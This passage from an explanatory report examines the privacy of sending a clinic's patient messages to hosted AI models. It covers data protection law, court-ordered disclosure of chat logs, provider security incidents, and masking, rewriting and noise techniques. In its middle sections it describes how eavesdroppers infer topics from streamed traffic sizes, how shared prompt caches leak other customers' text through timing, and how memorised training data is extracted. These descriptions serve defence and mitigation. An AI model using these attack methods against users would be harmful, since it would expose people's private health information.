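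Many providers offer a standard contract that describes them as a processor throughout. The law firm Fylgia warns in *Who is responsible for personal data when an AI model is fine-tuned?* (2026) that such a contract may not be enough when one company has several roles. The clinic should look in particular for any clause that lets the provider use customers' text to develop its own products. A receptionist who pastes Marta's message into a personal chatbot account has no processor contract.

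The provider will probably use other companies (sub-processors), for which it needs the clinic's permission. If that permission is general, the provider must announce any change of sub-processor so that the clinic can object. It must also impose the same data protection duties on each sub-processor, and it is liable to the clinic if a sub-processor fails to meet those duties. The clinic should compare the provider's list of sub-processors with the route the text actually takes. If the clinic uses OpenAI's European address, the list should include Cloudflare, which decrypts the traffic. If it picks a Claude model in Microsoft's catalogue, it should find out what role Anthropic has.

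The last step before launch is a data protection impact assessment, a written examination of the risks to the people concerned and how to reduce them. The GDPR requires one for large-scale processing of health data. The clinic's project also has three of the risk factors that Barberá lists: sensitive data, a large volume of data, and data subjects who are vulnerable as patients. A single doctor's practice might fall below the large-scale threshold, but 10,000 messages are reason enough to do the assessment.

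The assessment must be able to end in a decision not to proceed. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), written for a separate treaty on data protection, warn against using a risk assessment to legitimise a project, because some uses should never begin. If the clinic finds a high risk that it cannot reduce, the GDPR requires it to consult the regulator before going ahead.

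Small organisations can reuse some of this work. In Denmark, the government's IT agency, Statens It, and its finance agency prepared an assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot that other public authorities can draw on for their own. A clinic could not simply copy it, because the assessment's first use case covers internal work, such as summarising a report, and leaves out tasks directed at citizens.

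### When participants agreed to something narrower

Researchers have usually also promised their participants confidentiality. Suppose a university researcher interviews Marta about her recovery. Marta signs a consent form that allows the research team to analyse the interview and says nobody else will read it. A year later, the researcher wants to use a hosted model to sort the transcripts by theme.

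Marta's signature recorded her agreement to take part, which research ethics requires. It may also have been the legal basis for processing her data under the GDPR. If so, the researcher cannot rely on it for anything she did not agree to. Many universities rely on their public task instead, which gives researchers more freedom to reuse data, because the GDPR generally treats further scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards.

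This flexibility does not solve the researcher's problem. The purpose is still to analyse the interviews, but the form ruled out sending them to another company. A good processor contract might make the transfer lawful under the GDPR's rules on processors, but it would not release her from that promise. She could ask the participants again, with her ethics committee's approval, or run a model on the university's own machines. She might have needed neither if the form had mentioned service providers working under the university's instructions.

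Training a model on the transcripts would be a further use of the data. In an example from *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a company that tunes a support system on its customers' earlier conversations needs either new consent or another valid basis for that use. The researcher should also use an account that the university has approved, because the university is usually the controller and has no contract with the provider of her personal account.

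### Text that leaves the EU

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area so that organisations cannot escape its rules by sending data abroad. The simplest way to comply is to rely on an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. For the United States, the Commission's decision of July 2023 covers only companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The clinic has to check that its provider is one of them.

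It should also plan for the possibility that the framework will be struck down. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, both because American surveillance practices did not meet European standards of privacy and redress. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged their successor, the Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, and he appealed on 31 October.

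*Case C-703/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists Latombe's four grounds of appeal. Two concern the Data Protection Review Court, the American body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance. Latombe argues that the rules on appointing and dismissing its judges do not make it independent, and that it is not a tribunal established by law. He also objects that American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, and that the president can secretly update the aims of this collection. On 19 November 2026, Duball reported that the Court of Justice had still not ruled.

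Meanwhile, a second threat to the framework had appeared. The framework relies on the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to make companies keep their promises, and EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss an FTC commissioner without cause. noyb is the campaign group of Max Schrems, whose cases brought down the two earlier frameworks. Its *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* counts 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision on the framework and calls on the Commission to withdraw that decision. In July, the European Data Protection Board asked the Commission to review it. More than seven months before the ruling, Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, had described the framework as politically fragile and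 vulnerable to shifts in Washington.

The framework is still in force, despite noyb's headline, and the clinic can rely on it until the Commission withdraws it or the Court annuls it. Duball reports that at the IAPP Europe Congress, a privacy conference, the American official in charge said the FTC could still enforce companies' commitments. His European counterpart said the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework and does not affect other legal routes for transfers.

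The most common of those routes is standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to protect the data to a European standard. The clinic would be wise to include them in its contract as a fallback, although they would help more with the FTC problem than with Latombe's case. This is because, since the 2020 judgment, an organisation that relies on the clauses has to consider whether the recipient country's surveillance laws would prevent the recipient from keeping that promise. If the Court agreed with Latombe about surveillance and redress, the clinic would have to reconsider the clauses too.

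Storing text in a European data centre reduces the number of transfers but does not rule them out. If an engineer in California opens a log in Frankfurt, that is also a transfer. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid warrant or order can require a communications or cloud company subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the company stores it. This may include data held by a European subsidiary if the American parent controls it. Under the GDPR, however, a foreign court's order is not sufficient grounds for a transfer unless an international agreement supports it, so a provider could be unable to obey both laws.

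An American prosecutor is unlikely to want Marta's message, and the clinic can reasonably rate this risk as low. The clinic can reduce the risk further with zero data retention, since a provider cannot hand over text it no longer has, although a court could order the provider to start keeping records. A provider with no American parent or operations would largely avoid the CLOUD Act. The EDPS evidently considers the remaining risk acceptable for some of its work, because GPT@EC sends text to Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud when a user picks a model that runs there. Other models run on the Commission's own servers.

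### The American rules for health data

HIPAA is narrower than the GDPR. It applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle health information for them. An interview transcript that falls under the GDPR in Europe may therefore fall outside HIPAA at an American university.

If the clinic were American, it would have to sign a business associate agreement with the provider before sending messages that identify patients. Like a processor contract, the agreement limits what the provider may do with the information and requires it to protect the information, report breaches and pass the same restrictions on to subcontractors. The clinic would not need Marta's permission to use her information for treatment. The agreement can also let the provider use health information for its own management and administration, which arguably permits more checking for misuse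 than Article 9 does.

### What self-hosting changes

If the clinic runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider receives the messages. The clinic then needs no processor contract for the model and has no sub-processors to monitor, and questions about transfers and the provider's own purposes don't arise. The company that sold the server normally has no role under the GDPR. IMY says this changes if the seller also moves the clinic's databases or logs to the new machine, because it is then handling personal data for the clinic. A technician who glimpses a message while fixing a software fault does not necessarily become a processor. If the clinic rents the server from a cloud company instead, it needs a processor contract and may have to deal with transfers.

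When the clinic runs the model itself, it still needs a legal basis, an Article 9 condition and an impact assessment, though there should be fewer risks from outsiders to assess. It must still inform patients, answer their requests and limit the data it uses. Security takes more work, because the clinic can no longer rely on a provider's specialists to protect the machine that runs the model.

If the clinic hosts the model itself, it also has to consider whether the model's parameters, or weights, contain personal data, a question that customers of a hosted model seldom face. Some of the text used to train the model was about real people. If the weights do contain personal data, the clinic is storing information about strangers on its server.

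Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concluded that a language model's weights do not contain personal data. Its paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, which predates the EDPB's opinion, starts from the way models break text into tokens. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the weights record how such fragments tend to follow one another across the whole training set. HmbBfDI contrasts these fragments with an internet address or a vehicle identification number, which is meant to identify a particular user or car. It accepts that attackers have extracted training text from models, but doubts that this makes the weights personal data, because the law counts only means of identification that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort. The researchers who carried out one such attack put its cost at 200 dollars. HmbBfDI replies that this covered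 25 million queries, but not the expertise or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text to confirm that they were genuine.

The EDPB took a different view in December 2024. It considers that a model's parameters can "absorb" personal data, and that information may relate to a person even when it is stored in a form nobody can read directly. On this view, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that data from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators have to judge each model separately. The EDPB does not hold that every model's parameters contain personal data, but it does say that developers cannot assume theirs don't.

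The EDPB has the better argument. Splitting a name into fragments does not remove the information if the model can reliably put them back together, just as storing a letter as a string of numbers does not make it anonymous. HmbBfDI's point about the effort of checking results against the training set is also weaker than it sounds, because a researcher needs that comparison to prove where a telephone number came from, but a stalker can call the number without it. HmbBfDI makes a stronger point that a model, unlike an encrypted file, does not preserve its original text in full. How much of the training text anyone can recover differs from model to model, which is a good reason to examine each one individually.

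The disagreement affects what the clinic has to do before it downloads a model. HmbBfDI holds that a developer's unlawful training does not make it unlawful for someone else to use the model. The EDPB expects an organisation that deploys a model containing personal data to make an appropriate check of whether the developer created it unlawfully. The organisation should look at where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement, in detail that matches the risk. The clinic's check can be fairly short because its software can reject any output other than "urgent" or "not urgent", so a stranger's address is unlikely to appear.

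The clinic would need to be more careful if it trained the model further on its own patients' messages. Attackers have recovered training text from models tuned for particular tasks, and the clinic's weights might then contain Marta's message. HmbBfDI recommends artificial training data where suitable, as in the project that taught a triage model with invented patient messages. If the clinic does use real messages, it should protect the resulting weights as it protects the messages. It should be especially wary of publishing the weights for other clinics to use because, as the ICO warns, nobody can take back a model after its release.

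## How has text held by providers been exposed?

OpenAI has had to give millions of users' conversations to its opponents' lawyers in a copyright case. Earlier in the case, a court stopped it from deleting text it had promised to delete.

### The New York Times lawsuit

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had copied its articles to build their models. Other news organisations later brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs, which might show it reproducing their articles for users, but OpenAI was routinely deleting some of the logs.

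Magistrate judge Ona Wang at first refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, and OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. On 13 May 2025, she ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *Order*).

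According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the court's order to preserve data applied to the API as well as to consumer accounts. If a clinic had relied on OpenAI's usual 30-day deletion, OpenAI would have kept its patients' messages indefinitely because of an unrelated lawsuit. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI stored none of their text. The court also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise.

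OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. OpenAI no longer had to hold conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It still stored some other data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team could open.

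The news organisations also wanted to read conversations. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) says they first demanded 1.4 billion. In a later court filing, News Plaintiffs (2026) said they had originally requested a sample of 120 million. The two sides settled on 20 million, which OpenAI drew at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024, excluding API and business customers. OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample and offered to search it for relevant chats instead. Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

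According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Judge Wang found three safeguards sufficient to protect users' privacy: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order governing use of the material. Judge Stein added that ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls the government wiretaps, because they had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI. This reasoning does not apply to people whom a user mentions, as Marta mentions Ewa.

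OpenAI had trouble removing the identifying details. Its first version, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions by an AI tool. Judge Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the result unusable. OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, but the news organisations complain that it still hides too much, including their own names and web addresses. Users want their details hidden, but they cannot check whether the tool missed any.

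In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported. The logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop its models reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). News Plaintiffs state that OpenAI had gathered the 78 million by June 2023 for its own tests and had already removed identifying details. The clinic might never learn about a test collection like this if it asked only how long a provider keeps misuse logs.

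On 9 July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it spent two years falsely denying that it could search its logs, kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order, and destroyed virtually all its API logs. OpenAI rejects the accusations, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). If it did keep deleting conversations, some users' text was less exposed than it would have been under the order, though those users could not have known this.

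Judge Wang told both sides to propose a timetable for their replies (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026, *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times*). In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling that could decide the copyright claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

OpenAI and Anthropic have both handed over users' conversations. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* notes that Anthropic agreed to produce five million in another case, and that Judge Wang relied on this example.

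### Police and government requests

Police and other authorities ask providers for data about particular users. OpenAI received 71 government requests in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information from 132 accounts in response, according to its transparency report. That is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, although the number of requests may have grown since.

In October 2025, Forbes reported what it called the first known American warrant for a person's ChatGPT prompts. Investigators were looking for the operator of a child abuse site, who had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT.

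Under zero data retention, a provider could normally hand over only account details, such as the customer's name and payment records. The clinic's account identifies the clinic rather than its patients. Police who wanted Marta's message would probably ask the clinic, which has the message and knows who sent it.

### Security failures

Four incidents show how much the consequences depend on which system fails.

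| Incident | What got out | Who was affected | Would zero data retention have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT fault, March 2023 | Titles of other users' chats; some subscribers' payment details | Consumers | Not available for these accounts |
| DeepSeek database, January 2025 | Chat text, secret keys and system logs | DeepSeek's users; number unknown | Yes, if it covered the system logs |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Names, email addresses and approximate locations | Mainly holders of OpenAI API accounts | No |
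| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Passwords and access keys | Organisations that installed the software | Only by leaving less for a thief to fetch |

A bug in open-source software used by ChatGPT sometimes sent one user's data to another, without any attacker being involved. People saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own list. A title such as "Blood clot after knee surgery" can reveal a good deal.

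DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, left a database open to the internet without a password. The database held more than a million lines of logs, some with readable chat text. The security company Wiz found it while examining DeepSeek's public web addresses, and DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. DeepSeek's engineers had been logging this information to run the service, so the clinic should ask whether a provider's promise to store no prompts also applies to its operational logs.

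An attacker copied customer records from the systems of Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used to study visits to the website where customers manage their API accounts. OpenAI reported that the records contained no prompts, answers, passwords or API keys, and it stopped using Mixpanel. The records would not have included Marta's message, but they might have included details about the clinic's programmer, which a thief could have used to write a convincing email asking for the clinic's API key.

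LiteLLM is a free program that passes an organisation's requests to different providers, so the organisation can switch models without rewriting its code. It needs access keys for each provider. In March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions to the public library from which programmers install Python software. The added code searched each machine it ran on for passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers. A thief with the clinic's key could run up a large bill, and might also download patient messages from a bulk file that the clinic had forgotten to delete.

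### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper on the clinic's encrypted connection, such as an internet provider or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, can learn something from the amount of data alone. This is because encryption adds only a fixed amount to the length of each piece of text. Many services stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it, so the eavesdropper can record the size of each piece and the time between pieces. Answers on the same subject tend to produce similar patterns.

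McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested how much these patterns reveal for 28 hosted models. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers to identify the money laundering question from the sizes and timings, and tested them on 20 versions they had held back. Their score combines precision and recall over all possible thresholds; 100% is perfect and guessing gives about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models. Google's models scored between 82% and 84%, and Amazon's Nova models between 71% and 78%.

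A real eavesdropper would be looking for much rarer conversations, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated the results with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

Their data cannot establish this. Even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,900, by the usual 95% bound of three divided by the number of trials. At that rate, the eavesdropper would get about 13 false alarms for every conversation correctly identified. McDonald and Bar Or also advise reading the projection conservatively. But they found that the attack improved with more training data, and an eavesdropper who watched the same person over many conversations could be more confident than one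 who saw a single exchange.

OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding text of random length to each piece of a streamed answer. On one model hosted by Microsoft, this reduced the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think this probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. Even a small drop matters because a few more false alarms make a large difference when the target is one conversation in 10,000. In the main experiment, a model with a score of 93.4% had a projected precision of only 2.3% when the eavesdropper tried to find a tenth of the target conversations.

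Providers can also send several tokens together, which worked well for most of the models tested, or add fake packets, which doubles or triples the traffic. Mistral and xAI have introduced defences as well, according to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, which found no indication that anyone had used the attack outside research. Zero data retention does not prevent the attack, because the eavesdropper gets the information from the network rather than the provider's storage.

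The clinic can avoid most of this risk by turning streaming off, as Paganini's *AI chat privacy at risk* suggests to users generally, because it needs only a short label and has no reason to receive it in pieces. But "not urgent" is four characters longer than "urgent", so the size of the reply could still reveal the label. McDonald and Bar Or also describe an earlier attack, by Zhang and colleagues, that uses the total response time to estimate how many tokens the model wrote and so infer which category it chose. The clinic could ask for the labels A and B instead. Even if the label leaked, an eavesdropper outside the clinic would learn only that some patient had sent an urgent message, not which patient.

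### What a shared cache reveals

Providers use a prompt cache to store the model's calculations for the beginning of a prompt. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the model can reuse those calculations, which saves computing time and produces a faster answer. If different customers share a cache, an attacker can send a guess at someone else's prompt and time the answer. An unusually fast answer suggests that another customer has recently sent text with the same beginning.

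Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 API providers for such caches. They repeatedly sent a prompt from one account and then a prompt with the same beginning from another. They compared response times for the second prompts with those for new prompts, using a statistical test to distinguish the effect of a cache from ordinary variation in speed. They detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them, including OpenAI, customers shared a cache for at least one model. The researchers told the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as separating the caches of different organisations.

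An attacker would find it very hard to guess Marta's message this way. The guess has to match from the first word, so the attacker would need the clinic's exact instruction and worked examples, followed by what Marta wrote. A standard letter in which only the name and diagnosis change would be easier to guess. Zero data retention does not necessarily remove the risk, since OpenAI's version still allows cached calculations. The clinic should ask the provider whether other customers share its cache.

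### Text that comes back out of a model

If a provider trains a model on a text, other people may be able to get parts of that text from the model. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each next token in the training text. The model mostly learns general patterns this way, but it can also learn passages word for word (memorisation), especially ones that appear many times. Someone who supplies a passage's opening words may then get the rest.

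Carlini and colleagues demonstrated memorisation in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) by recovering hundreds of passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained real people's names, telephone numbers and email addresses, and some came from only one document. Memorisation is also an issue in the New York Times case. OpenAI has called the reproduction of articles "a rare bug", while the news organisations want the court to find that it was substantial and systematic.

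Memorisation is a risk for Marta only if someone trains a model on her message. The clinic can avoid this risk by using a provider that does not train on customers' text. Zero data retention adds protection because the provider keeps no copy to train on. If a receptionist pasted the message into a consumer account that allows training, the chance that anyone would extract it would be small, but deleting the chat afterwards would not remove its effect on a model already trained on it.

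### How common is exposure?

These cases do not show how likely a provider is to expose the clinic's text. The public knows about DeepSeek's database because Wiz looked for it and published what it found, and nobody knows how many similar databases have gone unreported. Estimating a rate would also require knowing how many requests providers handled safely. Large providers attract more researchers and lawsuits than small hosts, so a host with no known incidents may have had less scrutiny. For Whisper Leak, the lack of reported attacks is weak evidence of safety, because someone who only listens to traffic leaves no trace on the provider's machines.

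The clinic's own systems can leak too. In 2020, patients of the Finnish psychotherapy company Vastaamo received emails threatening to publish their therapy notes unless they paid. The attacker had obtained the records of about 33,000 patients from the company's poorly protected database. The clinic also has Marta's message in its records and may keep it for years after a provider has deleted its copy. Neither zero data retention nor self-hosting protects that original, and a badly configured server for a self-hosted model would give attackers another way in.

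## How much identifying detail can be masked before sending?

The clinic can limit the harm from a leak or a court order by removing identifying details before a message leaves its server, because a provider can lose or hand over only the text it receives. The usual method is masking, in which software finds the details and replaces them with placeholders.

### Masking Marta's message

The software usually starts with pattern rules, which identify details by their form. One rule might match a number next to the name of a month, and another might match characters on either side of an @ sign. In Marta's message, such rules would find "3 November" and little else, because names and towns have no fixed form.

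To find those, the software needs a name-recognition model, which is a small language model trained on text in which people have marked the names, places and organisations. It uses the surrounding words as well as the word itself. *Whistledown* (McMurray and Tirmazi, 2025) gives the example of the Korean name So, which is a name in "My friend So fell down the hill" but not in "So I fell down the hill". A simple list of names would match both.

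The clinic's software can also search the message for the name and address in Marta's patient record. This will catch "Marta Lindqvist" and "Aldermouth" even when the model misses them, provided she spelled them the same way. It may not catch Piotr or Ewa, who might not appear in her record.

The software then gives each detail a placeholder with a type and a number:

> Hello, [PERSON_1] here. I had my knee done on [DATE_1] and since last night the calf is hot and swollen and I get out of breath on the stairs. [PERSON_2] (my husband) says it can wait till Monday but my sister [PERSON_3] had a clot at 41. I'm the organ builder in [PLACE_1] and supposed to be up a ladder all week, is that ok?

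If Marta had mentioned Ewa twice, both mentions would become [PERSON_3], so the hosted model could link them to the same person. A lookup table that stays with the clinic records that [PERSON_3] stands for Ewa. The label "urgent" contains no names to restore, but if the clinic had asked for a draft reply, the answer might begin "Dear [PERSON_1]", and the software would use the table to put Marta's name back.

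The table used to restore the names is itself sensitive. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that holds it only in memory and discards it after each answer. If the program crashes, nobody can restore the names in that answer, but a thief would also find no table on disk.

Some tools insert realistic substitutes instead of placeholders, so that Marta becomes Lena and Ewa becomes Ruth. This makes the detector's mistakes harder to spot, because an "Ewa" the detector missed stands out among bracketed placeholders but not among invented names.

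The masked message still describes an organ builder whose sister had a clot at 41, because most detectors aren't designed to find occupations or family histories. Detectors can also miss details they are designed to find.

### The arithmetic of missed details

A detector's recall is the share of identifying details it finds, and the leak rate is the share still in the text when the clinic sends it. Even at 95% recall, one missed name can be enough to identify someone.

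Apart from the date, Marta's message mentions three people and a town. Suppose the detector has a 95% chance of finding each of these four details, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Among 10,000 messages like hers, about 1,855 would leave the clinic with at least one detail exposed.

The misses are unlikely to be independent, since a patient who misspells one name may well misspell another. The detector would still miss 2,000 of the 40,000 details, which could affect anywhere from 500 messages, if the misses always came four at a time, to 2,000, if each fell in a different message. If the misses were independent, the clinic would need a recall of about 99.75% to reduce the number of affected messages to 100.

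If a search for details from the patient record reliably finds Marta's name and town, the detector has only two details left to find, and the number of exposed messages falls substantially, to about 975.

Longer documents are harder to mask completely. In *TIDE 2.0* (2026), a masking program found 88% of the identifying details in 1,381 Stanford clinical notes, which averaged 7.4 details each. At that rate, a note with seven details would have a 41% chance of being fully masked.

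### A comparison on invented prompts

Agyemang and colleagues compared several methods on 1,300 invented prompts, with 4,014 sensitive details marked. They used templates to produce the prompts: 500 prose documents with personal details, 300 configuration files with passwords and access keys, 300 pieces of company code or logs, and 200 passages that identify someone only through context, such as one about "the CFO of Acme Corp whose wife works at the competitor".

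A detail counted as leaked if all of it, or a fragment of at least four characters, was sent. The table shows the combined rate of whole and partial leaks.

| Method | Personal details in prose | Passwords and keys | Identity implied by context | Company code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pattern rules alone | 81.2% | 52.1% | 100% | 90.5% |
| Rules and name recognition | 15.3% | 31.8% | 95.0% | 58.5% |
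| The same, plus rewriting | 13.9% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 55.8% |
| Rules and name recognition, plus random noise | 17.6% | 30.3% | 95.0% | 51.7% |
| Local routing alone | 6.3% | 24.2% | 46.8% | 59.9% |
| Local routing, rules and name recognition | 1.2% | 6.3% | 44.5% | 38.1% |
| The same, plus rewriting | 0.6% | 6.4% | 43.6% | 31.3% |

In the prose documents, rules and name recognition together caught every email address and telephone number, but left 12.3% of people's names and 25.9% of organisations' names completely unmasked. The software missed 79.8% of staff numbers until the researchers added a rule for the numbers' format, and then it missed none. The clinic could write a similar rule for its patient numbers in a few minutes.

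Masking removed most personal details from prose but did almost nothing about identity implied by context, where the leak rate was still 95%. Deleting "Acme Corp" leaves the job, the marriage and the rival firm in the text. The four-character rule is a poor measure for such passages because it also counts fragments of ordinary words, so Agyemang and colleagues used a small language model to check whether 20 of the passages still identified the person or organisation. By this test, 95% of the masked passages were classed as identifying, the same share as for the unmasked ones, as were all of the rewritten ones. Twenty passages judged by a small model are weak evidence on their own, but the explanation that the remaining context reveals identity is convincing, and it applies equally to the organ builder in Aldermouth.

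Local routing produced the lowest leak rates, mostly because it avoided sending the text. A small model on the customer's machine sorts prompts into simple and complex, answers the simple ones and sends the rest to the hosted model. It kept 94.4% of the prose prompts, and the ones it sent contained 6.3% of the details. Masking and rewriting then reduced the leak rate to 0.6%, so about a tenth of the details in the prompts that were sent still got out. For identity implied by context, that share was more than nine-tenths.

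The researchers did not test the quality of the small model's own answers. Routing is also less useful when every prompt asks the same question. If a small local model can reliably tell whether one patient message is urgent, the clinic may have little reason to send the others to a hosted model.

Invented prompts are probably easier to mask than real ones, since templates produce tidier, less varied text than patients write. The test also provides little evidence of how masking affects the quality of the answers. In a small side experiment, a model answered masked and unmasked versions of the same prompts, and a judge model preferred the answer to the unmasked one 75–80% of the time, in samples of 20 to 50. This figure measures how often the judge preferred the unmasked answer, not how much better it was, and nobody checked whether either answer was correct, so it doesn't show that the loss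 of quality was modest, as Agyemang and colleagues describe it.

### Rewriting the message

Masking replaces details one at a time. A local language model can instead rewrite the whole message, keeping the question and leaving out the person. Marta's might become:

> The patient recently had knee surgery. Since last night, the calf has been hot and swollen, and the patient has been breathless on the stairs. A sibling had a blood clot at 41. The patient's work involves ladders.

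This removes the organ building, which masking missed. But a model that rephrases a message can also lose or invent details. If it dropped the breathlessness, the hosted model would assess a less alarming message, and nothing in the text would show the omission. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* tested nine models on 3,650 records from a British hospital group and found that the smaller general-purpose language models often removed too much or made up content.

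Agyemang and colleagues' program checks each rewritten prompt and uses the masked version instead if fewer than 70% of the technical terms have survived. It rejected the rewrites of 7 of the 500 prose documents and 33 of the 200 passages with implied identities. This threshold is too low for medical messages, because a rewrite of Marta's message could keep the knee, the calf and the clot, omit the breathlessness, and still pass with 75%.

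Rewriting reduced the leak rate for prose only slightly, from 15.3% to 13.9%. It did little for implied identities because the relationships were often what the prompt was about. The clinic's task is easier in one respect because it can tell the model to drop occupations, which seldom affect urgency, but it can't drop the sister's clot. Rewriting took about 1.9 seconds per prose prompt in this test, compared with 0.02 seconds for masking. For 10,000 messages handled one after another, that is about five hours rather than three minutes.

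Anonymising a document can work well when the later task depends on its gist. *Transforming Sensitive Documents into Quantitative Data* (2025) turned Swedish court texts into anonymised English summaries and trained simple prediction models on the originals and on the summaries. The models trained on the summaries did better on four of five tasks. The exception was predicting the court's location, the kind of detail that anonymising removes.

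### Adding random noise

Unlike the methods described so far, adding random noise doesn't depend on recognising what is sensitive. The software changes parts of the text at random, so a reader cannot be sure what the original was.

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of how unsure the reader must be. Let M be the random procedure, x and x′ any two possible originals, and y any possible output. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, in every case,

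Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y].

Epsilon (ε) limits how many times as likely an output can be under one original text as under another. At ε = 0, the original has no effect on the output, so the output reveals nothing about it and is useless. The limit is about 2.7 times at ε = 1 and about 245 times at ε = 5.5. A smaller ε gives more privacy but does more damage to the text.

*Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps each character with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 93) and otherwise replaces it with one of the other 93 printable characters, chosen at random. At ε = 5.5, about 72% of characters stay the same. The hosted model receives the garbled text and repairs it before doing its task. It can work out that "cbrr/MpondenXe" was "correspondence" because the word is common and the context helps,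 but it has fewer clues for a rare surname.

They tested this on 1,304 medical records with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and counted the words it restored exactly.

| ε | Ordinary words restored | Sensitive words restored |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.6% |
| 5.0 | 42.9% | 6.0% |
| 5.5 | 70.0% | 17.9% |
| 6.0 | 83.1% | 33.9% |
| 7.0 | 92.5% | 74.1% |

The researchers recommend ε = 5.5 for this model. At that setting, summaries of the garbled records were about 80% similar to summaries of the originals, on a measure that compares meaning.

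This is a poor trade-off for the clinic because the model recovered more than a sixth of the sensitive words but failed to restore nearly a third of the ordinary ones, and "breath" could be among those lost. Short names get the least protection. At ε = 5.5, the chance that noise leaves every letter unchanged is about 5% for "Lindqvist", 20% for "Marta" and 38% for "Ewa".

The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because it covers each character separately and the ε values add up. For the five letters of "Marta" the total is 27.5, which allows a ratio of almost 900 billion. In practice, the protection depends on the model failing to guess rare words, and a stronger model may guess better. Arachchige and colleagues advise choosing ε by testing against a strong model, and note that someone with a list of patients could narrow down the candidates. The method does not hide the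 organ builder, because "organ" and "builder" are common words that the model is supposed to restore.

The method's advantage is that it garbles identifiers no detector would recognise, such as an unusual internal reference number. Noise can also replace whole words with similar ones, as in Agyemang and colleagues' comparison. At their setting of ε = 4, this changed only about 1.8% of eligible words, too few to make much difference.

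### Results on clinical and legal text

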